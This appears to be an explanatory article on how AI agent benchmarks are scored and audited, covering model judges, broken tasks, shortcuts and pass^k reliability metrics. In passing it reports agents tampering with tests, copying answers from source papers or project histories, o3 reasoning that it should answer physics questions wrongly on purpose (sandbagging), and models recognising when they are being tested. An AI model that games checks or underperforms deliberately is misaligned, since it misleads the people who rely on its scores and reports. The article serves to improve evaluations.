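A rubric for the cancellation might award 0.1 for identifying the customer, 0.2 for finding the right booking, 0.2 for establishing that she qualifies, 0.1 for getting her consent, and 0.4 for cancelling the trip. An agent that does everything except cancel the trip scores 0.6, even though the customer still has a ticket she can't use.

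The first four items are milestones, meaning intermediate results. A progress rate is the share of milestones an agent has reached. Some versions use the highest share reached at any point in the run, so an agent keeps credit for a milestone even if it later undoes the work.

The two kinds of score can rank agents differently. Suppose each of ten tasks has five equally weighted milestones, and reaching the last one completes the task. Agent A reaches the first four milestones in every task but never finishes one. Agent B finishes six tasks and reaches one milestone in each of the other four.

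| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average partial score | 80% | (6 × 100% + 4 × 20%) / 10 = 68% |
| Tasks finished | 0% | 60% |

Someone who plans to check and complete the work might prefer A. Someone who wants to hand over the job should choose B.

A milder version of this happened in STAGE-Claw, which marks each task out of 100 and counts a score above 60 as a pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher average score than Gemini 3.1 Pro, 69.4 to 65.5, but passed 26 of the 40 tasks (65 percent) to Gemini's 27 (67.5 percent). Since each model attempted each task once, one extra pass is no evidence that Gemini is more reliable, but it was enough to put Gemini ahead on pass rate.

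Anthropic argues for partial credit, saying that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is "meaningfully better" than one that fails immediately. That is true for a developer, who learns which step to fix. Partial scores also help when tasks are so hard that no agent completes any of them. But the weights are a matter of judgement, and doubling the weight on consent changes the score even if the agent does exactly the same thing.

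Poorly designed partial credit can also reward an agent for doing nothing. If a task requires changing one of the mock airline's 2,000 reservations, an agent that does nothing leaves the other 1,999 correct. It would get 99.95 percent if the score were the share of correct reservations. The grader should therefore give credit only for the changes the task requires, and deduct for any others.

One compromise is to make some items compulsory and weight the rest. A grader could require the correct final database, then give marks for how clearly the agent explained the refund. But all-or-nothing scoring is still the usual choice. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the common form of reward for a run and reports finding few benchmarks that grade individual turns.

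Detailed rubrics take time to build. Liang and colleagues had a language model write each task, its hidden solution and a program to score it. A second model then checked the result and sent faulty tasks back for repair, an average of 2.67 times, before people reviewed them. Each accepted task cost about $35 to $40 and took one to two hours.

### Why not compare the agent with an expert's path?

Most tasks have many correct runs, so a recording of one correct run is a poor answer key. In the cancellation, the agent can open either booking first, ask for the customer's details together or separately, and check the insurance before or after asking why she wants to cancel. Three independent choices with two options each give eight equally good runs, and ten such choices would give 1,024. A grader that accepts only the recorded run fails all the others.

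Anthropic reports that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls made its tests "overly brittle". In most cases, it recommends grading what the agent produced.

Grading against a reference path can also pass bad runs. If the grader compares only the names of the tools, an agent can make every call in the recorded order and still cancel the Denver trip. Comparing the details of each call would catch this, but it would also reject more good runs. Milestones can also reject good runs when they describe one particular route. "Opened the Seattle booking" is a bad milestone if the agent can learn everything it needs from a search result.

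Requiring a specific action makes more sense when the task itself demands it. Anthropic's sample refund task requires an identity check and a refund of no more than $100, along with a check of the final records. The agent can choose its other steps.

### How accurate are model judges?

A program can't easily check whether a research report is thorough or a reply is tactful, so many benchmarks use another language model to grade the run. This judge reads the task and a record of what the agent did, often with a rubric, then writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. It can accept unexpected solutions and unfamiliar wording, but it costs more than a script and may give different verdicts on the same run. Anthropic advises developers to let the judge answer "Unknown", to grade each quality separately, and to compare the verdicts with those of human experts.

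Lù and colleagues made that comparison for web agents. They collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models, across five benchmarks. Six experts labelled the runs as successes or failures, and the team compared those labels with the verdicts of 12 model judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based graders. They used two measures:

precision = successful runs the grader passed / all runs the grader passed

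recall = successful runs the grader passed / all successful runs

The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, had a recall of 83.1 percent and a precision of 69.8 percent, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. The rule-based graders had a precision of 83.8 percent but a recall of 55.9 percent, so they rejected 44 percent of the successful runs. When a second expert labelled one set of runs, the two experts agreed on 89.3 percent of them.

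These errors changed the agents' scores considerably. The table shows success rates on WebArena tasks according to each grader.

| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The three columns describe the same runs, so the differences come entirely from the grading. The judge scored every agent too high, and the rules were too strict. Both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts scored Qwen2.5-VL nine points lower.

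Many of the judge's mistakes came from accepting the agent's own account. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had "identified and purchased" the product. In another run, the agent opened the wrong product while its notes described the right one. The judge had no screenshot and relied on the notes. Giving the judge more evidence didn't always help. A judge using GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5 percent with a screenshot of the final page, and 62.1 percent when it also had a structured text version of the page.

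Precision also depends on how often the agents succeed, so these figures don't apply directly to newer agents. Suppose a judge passes 83 percent of successful runs and 15 percent of failed ones. If 30 out of 100 runs succeed, it passes about 25 successes and 10.5 failures, for a precision of 70 percent. If 80 succeed, the same judge passes about 66 successes and 3 failures, for a precision of 96 percent.

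### Judges that can inspect the environment

A judge that could open the customer's order history could check what the agent said about the cereal. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges of this kind on 155 tasks and 516 trajectories, covering web research, files and databases, and office software. For the files, databases and office tasks, they first replayed the agent's actions to restore the environment to its final state. The judge could then use tools to open files, query the database or look at the screen before giving a verdict. For web research, it could search for evidence.

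Their measure is F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Tools that gave access to the environment raised GPT-5 mini's F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 percent and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3 percent. That put DeepSeek-V3.2, but not GPT-5 mini, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools, which scored 75.1 percent. GPT-5 mini gained the most on PowerPoint tasks, where its score rose from 45 to 76 percent, probably because a written record of clicks is a poor guide to what a slide looks like.

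Some of these scores are close to what a judge would get by passing every run. On a set with equal numbers of successes and failures, such a judge would have a precision of 50 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 of 67 percent. Shi and colleagues aimed for that balance in their file and database tasks, where GPT-5 mini with tools had an F1 of 68 percent on files and 67 percent on databases. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached about 73 percent on both.

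We can't tell from the 2025 and 2026 results how much judges have improved. The GPT-4o judge's F1 of 75.9 percent in the 2025 study is close to the best score in the 2026 study, but the two studies had different tasks, mixes of successes and failures, and reference labels. People checked most of the labels in the 2026 study, but those for a small group of web searches came from a majority vote of six language models, so a judge's score on those searches partly measures its agreement with other models.

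Inspection also makes grading slower and more expensive. For the office tasks, Shi and colleagues replayed each run on its own cloud machine. Giving DeepSeek-V3.2 more turns to investigate improved its verdicts on every type of task they tried, with the largest gains from the first few turns. More reasoning did not help as consistently. Raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its F1 to 76.0 percent, but the high setting lowered it to 73.8 percent.

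## When does a score misstate what the agent can do?

A score is good evidence of ability only if the tasks and the grader both work as intended. Zhu and colleagues call these two conditions task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. Each condition can fail in two ways, giving four kinds of error.

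| Error | What goes wrong | Example from the airline cancellation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken task | An able agent can't succeed | The customer's booking is missing from the database | Too low |
| Shortcut | An agent can succeed without the ability | The agent can read the answer key | Too high |
| False pass | The grader passes a run that didn't do the task | The grader ignores the Denver trip, which the agent also cancelled | Too high |
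| False failure | The grader rejects a run that did the task | The grader wants "5 to 7" and the agent wrote "five to seven" | Too low |

Errors in opposite directions can hide each other. Let s be the share of runs in which the agent did the task, f the share of those runs that the grader wrongly fails, and q the share of the other runs that it wrongly passes. Then

reported success rate = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)q

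Suppose an agent does the task in 60 of 100 runs. The grader wrongly fails 15 percent of those 60 runs, which is 9, and wrongly passes 10 percent of the other 40, which is 4. The reported success rate is then 60 − 9 + 4 = 55 percent. The grader misjudged 13 runs, but the score is only five points too low because the two kinds of error partly cancel.

### Ten benchmarks and a checklist

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on their study of 17 popular agent benchmarks and on faults that other researchers had reported. It covers the tasks, the grading, and how the designers report results. Its items include whether the designers clear leftover data before each run and whether the answer key lists every acceptable result. In July 2025, Zhu's team applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks, giving one point for each item a benchmark satisfied, and ran experiments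 to measure the faults they found. Seven benchmarks had faulty tasks, seven had faulty grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks, beating a GPT-4o agent that had scored 35 percent. The tasks it passed correctly require the database to be left unchanged, but doing nothing is a shortcut because an agent can leave the database unchanged without knowing any of the rules. A score near 38 percent is therefore no evidence of competence. Subtracting 38 points from every agent's score would still be wrong, since a competent agent may pass the same tasks by checking the rules and refusing the request.

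The faults elsewhere pushed scores in both directions:

| Benchmark | Fault | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents could tamper with the tests | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests varied the numbers in the inputs but not their shape or layout | Correctness overstated by 31 points |
| WebArena | Loose text matching, and a model judge that nobody had validated | Scores overstated by 1.4% to 5.2% |
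| OSWorld's browser tasks | Websites had changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score understated by 28 points |

Small scoring errors can change the ranking of agents with similar scores. Earlier research found that agents could pass 5.2 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect repairs, because the tests missed important cases. Zhu and colleagues report that, as a result, 24 percent of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

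They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security weaknesses in web applications. One of its graders counted signs of an attempted attack as proof that the attack worked. Another check had a gap in its network isolation that let agents pass without carrying out the attack. The repairs cut the overestimate by 33 percentage points, and security experts confirmed the improvement.

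### How many recorded failures are real?

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that graders had marked as failures. The runs came from OSWorld, WebArena, VisualWebArena (web tasks involving images), WorkArena (tasks in business software) and AssistantBench (questions about the live web). Two language models reviewed every run, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

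| Judgement | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent really failed | 122 | 81.3% |
| False failure | 16 | 10.7% |
| Broken task | 7 | 4.7% |
| Unclear from the record | 5 | 3.3% |

About 15 percent of the recorded failures were caused by the grader or the task, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 10 to 22 percent. In WebArena, the grader rejected correct answers in 5 of 23 runs. In AssistantBench, 5 of 23 runs could not succeed because search engines were down or required users to prove they were human. One OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. WorkArena had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, although samples this small can't show which benchmark is most reliable.

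The overall figure also depends on who reviews the runs. On the 104 shared runs, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7 percent for one of the models to 20.2 percent for one of the human groups. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their results can't be used to estimate how many of the recorded successes were false.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a false failure in τ²-bench. A customer asks an agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent cancels the right reservations, finds two others costing $402 and $306, and reports $708. The grader fails the run because its answer key lists $1,628, a total that includes flights the customer wanted to cancel.

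Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that such errors and ambiguities in the original airline tasks had made leading agents' rate of success in all five runs (pass^5) nearly 50 percent too low. A later version, τ-bench Verified, corrected dozens of invalid tasks, according to Keren and colleagues.

*Surfer 2* (2025) reports similar repairs to WebArena, correcting wrong labels on 71 tasks. Some of the errors were trivial, and others were serious enough to change whether an agent passed. The paper also warns that an agent's actions in one task can alter the website for the next, so a run may fail because of an earlier one.

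Broken tasks account for a larger share of failures as agents improve. Suppose 10 tasks in a set of 100 are broken. An agent that solves 45 of the 90 sound tasks fails 55 in total, and 18 percent of those are broken. An agent that solves 85 of the sound tasks fails only 15, and two thirds of those are broken. Near the top of the scale, differences between agents' scores may therefore come from faults in the test.

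### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

This was one of OpenAI's two reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six software engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks, which is 59.4 percent of those audited and 16 percent of the full 500. The 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had struggled with.

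In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the problem report didn't specify. One set required a particular function name, so a working repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug in a mathematics program, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

The other reason was contamination, which happens when a model has seen the tasks or their solutions in training. Many developers use the public projects behind SWE-bench as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem report for some tasks. This is strong evidence that they had seen part of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

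Contamination helps a model more when the tests are faulty. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that wasn't in the problem report, but the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. A model that hadn't learned this in training could write a good fix and still fail the tests.

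The same problem casts doubt on the 95.5 percent that Claude Mythos 5 scored in June. If the figure covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only about 22, so it must have passed at least 60 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered seriously flawed. The score alone doesn't show whether the model remembered the solutions, whether it inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or whether the reviewers were too harsh.

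The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. Many of the tests barely checked the feature the agent was supposed to build. One task's tests predated the fix for a bug that made a rule meaning "is not one of" behave like "is one of", so an agent had to reproduce the bug to pass.

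OpenAI's own audit reached a similar conclusion in July. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. AI agents working under human supervision identified 200 of them as broken, and software engineers identified 249. The estimate of about 30 percent comes from these counts. The engineers found tests that checked too little in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, more than twice the agents' figure. Such tests inflate scores, while overly strict ones lower them, so we can't tell from the audit whether the published scores were too high or too low overall.

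Models can also find answers during a run. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Kirgis and colleagues describe web agents that found a benchmark's data online and security agents that found solutions to their challenges in blog posts.

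### Does an unused shortcut matter?

A shortcut makes a task invalid even if no agent has taken it, because an agent could succeed without the ability the task is meant to test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about what it calls protocol validity. A score supports a claim about an ability only if the whole test, including the tools and files the agent can reach, can't be passed without that ability.

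A flawed test doesn't always produce a misleading score. If the designers leave an answer file within reach and the agent never uses it, that run's score can still be sound. But a stronger agent may later find and use the file, and its higher score would look like progress. Testers therefore have to check for shortcuts again whenever the agents change, even if the tasks stay the same.

Shao and colleagues used a language model to audit 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. A run counted as misleading only if the records showed that the test had a flaw and that the grader gave credit because of it. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, 331 of 494 successful runs (67 percent) counted as misleading. In most of them, the agent had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. The share was 24 of 36 on AutoLab and below 22 percent everywhere else, and five sets of tasks had no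 misleading runs.

These percentages can't be averaged into a rate for agent benchmarks in general, because five of the groups contained only runs that already looked suspicious. In a check against 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, the audit caught 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied, and wrongly flagged two others.

To measure how much a shortcut is worth, Shao and colleagues use a simple difference:

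gap = score with the shortcut − score without it

Five cases had a suitable comparison, and the score gaps ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gap came from WildClawBench, which gave full marks to an empty submission. The smallest came from Frontier Science, where runs that closely followed the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. Those two groups of runs may also differ in other ways. Five cases can show that the distortion is sometimes very large, but not how large it usually is.

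### Agents that recognise a test

Even with sound tasks and a perfect grader, a score can mislead if the agent behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. It might follow the airline's rules more carefully than it would with real customers, or less carefully because no real customer can lose a trip. It might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because doing too well would be penalised.

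In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They gave each model records of 413 test runs and 333 real interactions and asked which kind each was. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and among models from the same company, the newest did best.

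Some of that skill may come from easy cues. About three quarters of the test records were chats, many of them short questions and answers, while 44 percent of the real records came from agents, mostly doing coding. A model could beat chance by treating any short quiz question as a test. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the results don't show how often models consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested, or whether they act on it. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a recognition score alongside each safety result.

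### Which checks should testers run first?

The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing. Any task it passes has a shortcut or a faulty grader, unless doing nothing is the right response. This check would have caught the problem in τ-bench, the empty submission in WildClawBench, and a fault in WebArena, where the model judge accepted an empty reply when a question had no valid answer. Designers can keep tasks in which the agent should refuse, but they should also check that the agent gives the customer the right reason, and publish the do-nothing score next to the scores of real agents.

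Next, testers can run a reference solution through the same environment and grader. If it fails, the task is broken or the grader is wrong. Testers have to repeat this check because websites and software packages change after release. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks, even though its designers had reviewed the tasks extensively before release. Outside changes had affected 43 percent of the faulty tasks. The cheaper models that helped with the audit often gave conflicting answers about which tasks these changes had affected, so Buchanan and colleagues relied on rerunning the reference solution.

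Testing a grader on the reference solution can't show whether the grader rejects other correct solutions. In SWE-bench, for example, the original repair passes a test that requires a particular function name, because the programmer used that name. Designers also need to check that the grader passes different correct solutions and fails plausible wrong ones.

Next, designers should isolate each run by keeping answers and grading code where the agent can't read or change them, and by erasing everything left over from the previous run. Isolation is harder when the task requires the open web. For such tasks, Dong and colleagues advise recording the sources an agent retrieves, rather than banning web access, so that testers can see whether it found the answer key.

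Isolating the agent during a run doesn't help if the model saw the answers in training. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published tasks and having experts write new ones in private. Keren and colleagues generated new tasks automatically for the three τ²-bench services. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 82 and 94 percent on the existing tasks and between 28 and 61 percent on the new ones. Keren and colleagues deliberately made the new tasks harder, with vaguer customers and misleading records, so the drop doesn't prove memorisation.

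After running real agents, testers should read the records of surprising results. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking at easy tasks that every agent fails, which may be broken, and at agents that succeed only on the hard tasks, which may be using shortcuts. Kirgis and colleagues list two grading faults found by reading such records. One made Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on HCAST, a set of METR's tasks, 16 percent too low, and the other made Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench 17 percent too low. The records need to be complete. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one model reviewer found 8 false failures instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

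A full audit takes the most work, although software can narrow the search. The automated part of Buchanan and colleagues' audit caught 20 of the 28 faulty tasks (71.4 percent recall) but also raised 15 false alarms (57.1 percent precision), so people had to check every proposed repair. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) covers 168 benchmarks, including static ones. It flagged major faults in 137 of 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but in none of the 114 telephone tasks in τ²-bench. Auditors should sample successes as well as failures, because correcting false failures alone can only raise scores.

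Designers then have to release the repairs as a new version, and testers have to say which tasks they ran. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on 789 of the 812 tasks in WebArena-Verified, an audited version of WebArena, because the others needed a copy of Wikipedia that could not be downloaded. Even two scores on the same version may therefore come from different sets of tasks.

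Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on their corrected version, 2.1, to measure the effect of their repairs. Some scores rose by more than ten percentage points, while the two weakest agents did slightly worse, probably because most of the repaired tasks were too hard for them anyway. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the two versions and no agent moving more than three places. The faulty version would therefore have worked almost as well for choosing between those agents, but its scores misstated how much of the work an agent could do.

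## What do repeated runs show that one run hides?

Even with a sound task and an accurate grader, a single run of the airline cancellation can't show whether the agent would help the next customer with the same problem. An agent that passes once might always succeed, or it might have been lucky. Testers find out by resetting the environment and running the task again.

Suppose an agent succeeds in c out of n runs of a task. Yao and colleagues give formulas for estimating two probabilities besides the ordinary success rate. The last column shows the results for 8 successes in 10 runs, with k set to 2.

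| Measure | Meaning | Estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | The chance that one run succeeds | c/n | 80% |
| pass@k | The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds | 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) | 97.8% |
| pass^k | The chance that all k runs succeed | C(c, k) / C(n, k) | 62.2% |

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and it is zero if k is larger than n. Ten runs contain 45 pairs. Both runs succeeded in 28 pairs, so pass^2 is 28/45. Both failed in only one pair, so pass@2 is 44/45. Testers calculate these scores for each task and then average them over the tasks.

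The k runs can stand for k different customers in the same position. For the cancellation, pass^8 is then the chance that all eight customers get their refund.

### Why pass^8 isn't 0.8 to the eighth power

For the same 8 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass^8 is C(8, 8) / C(10, 8) = 1/45, or 2.2 percent. Raising 0.8 to the eighth power gives 16.8 percent. The two differ because 0.8 is the success rate measured over ten runs, not the agent's true rate. The power formula allows the same successful run to be counted more than once, while the estimator uses eight different runs, and only one of the 45 possible groups of eight contains no failure.

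The estimator that gives the smaller number is right on average, but its estimate from a single experiment can be further from the truth. If the agent's true success rate is 80 percent, its true pass^8 is 16.8 percent, so the estimate of 2.2 percent is much too low. If testers repeated the ten-run experiment many times, they would get an estimate of 0 whenever the agent succeeded seven times or fewer, 2.2 percent for eight successes, 20 percent for nine and 100 percent for ten. Weighted by how often each happens, these estimates average 16.8 percent. The power formula would average 28.7 percent, because lucky batches raise its estimate more than unlucky ones lower it.

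With 10 runs, the estimate of pass^8 can only be 0, 2.2, 20 or 100 percent. This is very coarse, so n should be well above k. With 80 successes in 100 runs, the estimate is 15.6 percent, close to the result of the power formula. When n equals k, a task scores 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise.

### Equal averages, different agents

If one agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on every task, and another always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails the rest, a benchmark that runs each task once would give them about the same score.

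| Agent | Success rate | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 6% | 94% |
| A third always, a third never, a third at even chance | 50% | 35% | 65% |
| Half always, half never | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The middle row resembles a real measurement. METR estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the agent should complete half the time. For an agent using GPT-5, a 2025 model, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. "Always" here means in every run, and METR normally makes six runs per task. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on a task would pass all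 six more than half the time.

A larger data set shows how far apart two agents with similar averages can be. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, introduced Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 customer-service and office-support tasks, and ran each model 20 times on every task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 had nearly the same success rate:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
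|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 runs | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks solved in none | 147 | 31 |
| pass@20 | 71.0% | 93.9% |
| pass^20 | 46.9% | 17.6% |

Astra usually solves a task on every run or on none, while Kimi-K3 can solve nearly every task, but only some of the time. Kimi-K3 solved at least 116 of the 147 tasks that Astra failed every time, so most of those tasks were possible. A business might prefer Astra if it could find out in advance which requests Astra handles, because it could send the others to people. This would work less well with Kimi-K3 because its failures are spread over so many tasks.

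The pass^20 figures come from the power formula. Li, Ko and colleagues knew the formula was biased but chose it because, with n and k both at 20, the unbiased estimator scores a task with 19 successes the same as a task with none. The power formula scores a task with 19 successes at 36 percent. The unbiased estimates are 45.6 percent for Astra and 13.4 percent for Kimi-K3, so the choice of formula doesn't affect the comparison much.

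### When is one success enough?

pass@k is the right measure when someone can cheaply check each attempt and throw away the bad ones. Yao and colleagues give the example of writing code that has good unit tests. If the agent needs eight attempts to produce a working program, the user runs the tests, keeps the one that passes and loses only the cost of the other seven. That cost matters when each attempt takes hours.

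Without a reliable check, knowing that one of eight answers is right is little help, because the user can't tell which. A faulty check can be worse, because pass@k gives the grading errors from the previous section more chances to inflate a score. If a grader wrongly passes 10 percent of failed runs, eight failed attempts have a 57 percent chance of producing at least one false pass.

pass^k suits work in which every attempt has consequences. The airline can't cancel the wrong trip seven times and keep the eighth conversation. Many jobs fall in between, because a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect. As Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, observe, an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works unsupervised.

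### Why the same agent succeeds and then fails

One possible cause of the differences between runs is the randomness with which language models pick their words. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero reduces it by making the model choose the likeliest word each time. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested this on OSWorld's desktop tasks, where an agent using GPT-5 had a pass@10 of about 78 percent but a pass^10 of about 36 percent. They removed the randomness from three smaller models that they could control fully. This raised pass^3 from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for one model and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for another, but lowered it from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for the third. All three models were still less likely to succeed three times in a row than once. Making the agent follow the same written plan in every run didn't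 consistently help either.

Small differences in the environment can also change the result. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs, pass^3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 61.2 to 55.7 percent.

Rewriting the tasks to state exactly what counted as success helped more, raising GPT-5's pass^3 from 45.4 to 57.6 percent and Claude's from 61.2 to 67.3 percent. For GPT-5, this worked about as well as keeping the vague instructions and allowing up to five retries after a failure, which gave 55.7 percent. The rewritten instructions drew on the grading scripts, however, so part of the gain came from telling the agent what the grader checked for. When a task has two reasonable readings and the grader accepts only one, an agent that alternates between them looks unreliable even if both results would satisfy a user.

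In tests with a simulated customer, some of the variation between runs comes from the customer. Two model judges reviewed 19,390 replies by Thinkingbox's simulated customers and flagged 6.3 percent for inventing an important fact or contradicting the record. Human reviewers checked a sample of those flags and confirmed only about half. Thinkingbox also counts system errors as failures, so one dropped connection in 20 runs keeps a task from counting as "always solved".

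The formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume that runs are independent, like separate tosses of a coin. According to *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), runs can share conditions, such as a prompt template or the state of a cache, and this changes both measures even if the average stays the same. Suppose an agent always succeeds when a search service is working and always fails when it is down, and the service is down half the time. Four runs on one afternoon will all succeed or all fail, so pass^4 is 50 percent, rather than the roughly 6 percent expected from independent runs. Testers who made all their runs that afternoon would measure a success rate of either 100 percent or 0, though the agent's average is 50.

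### Has reliability improved as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 GAIA questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults, and ran each task five times. They then changed the conditions in three ways:

- GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. One rewritten question begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?"
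- A program made the agent's tools fail at random, with a 20 percent chance of a fault such as a timeout at each call.
- The tools returned the same information in a different format, for example with renamed fields or another style of date.

The robustness score for each change is the success rate under the new conditions divided by the original success rate, capped at 1. If rewording lowers an agent's success rate from 60 to 48 percent, its score is 0.8.

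Consistency covers whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time, as well as whether it gets the same result. The formula for results is

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Five runs can't split evenly, so no task can score 0. An agent with a true success rate of 50 percent on every task would average 0.2.

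For predictability, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing each task. Rabanser and colleagues then sorted the N ratings into groups of similar confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration = 1 − [(n₁/N) × |success₁ − confidence₁| + (n₂/N) × |success₂ − confidence₂| + …]

Here n₁ is the number of ratings in group 1, and the vertical bars mean the absolute value of the gap. Suppose an agent is 90 percent confident on 20 tasks and completes 12 of them, and is 50 percent confident on another 20 and completes 10. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so its calibration is 1 − (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.85.

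Well-calibrated ratings aren't always useful. An agent that gives every task a 70 percent confidence rating and succeeds on 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor can't use its ratings to decide which results to check. The study also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, while safety violations are scored separately. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The improvement was moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA.

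Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Results still varied between runs for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

Most models handled tool faults and changed formats well, but they varied widely in how well they handled rewording. The fault test was fairly mild, though. In the published procedure, the software wrapped around each tool tries up to three times to recover from a fault, with success chances of 30, 50 and 70 percent. As a result, only about 2 percent of calls end in an error that the agent itself must handle.

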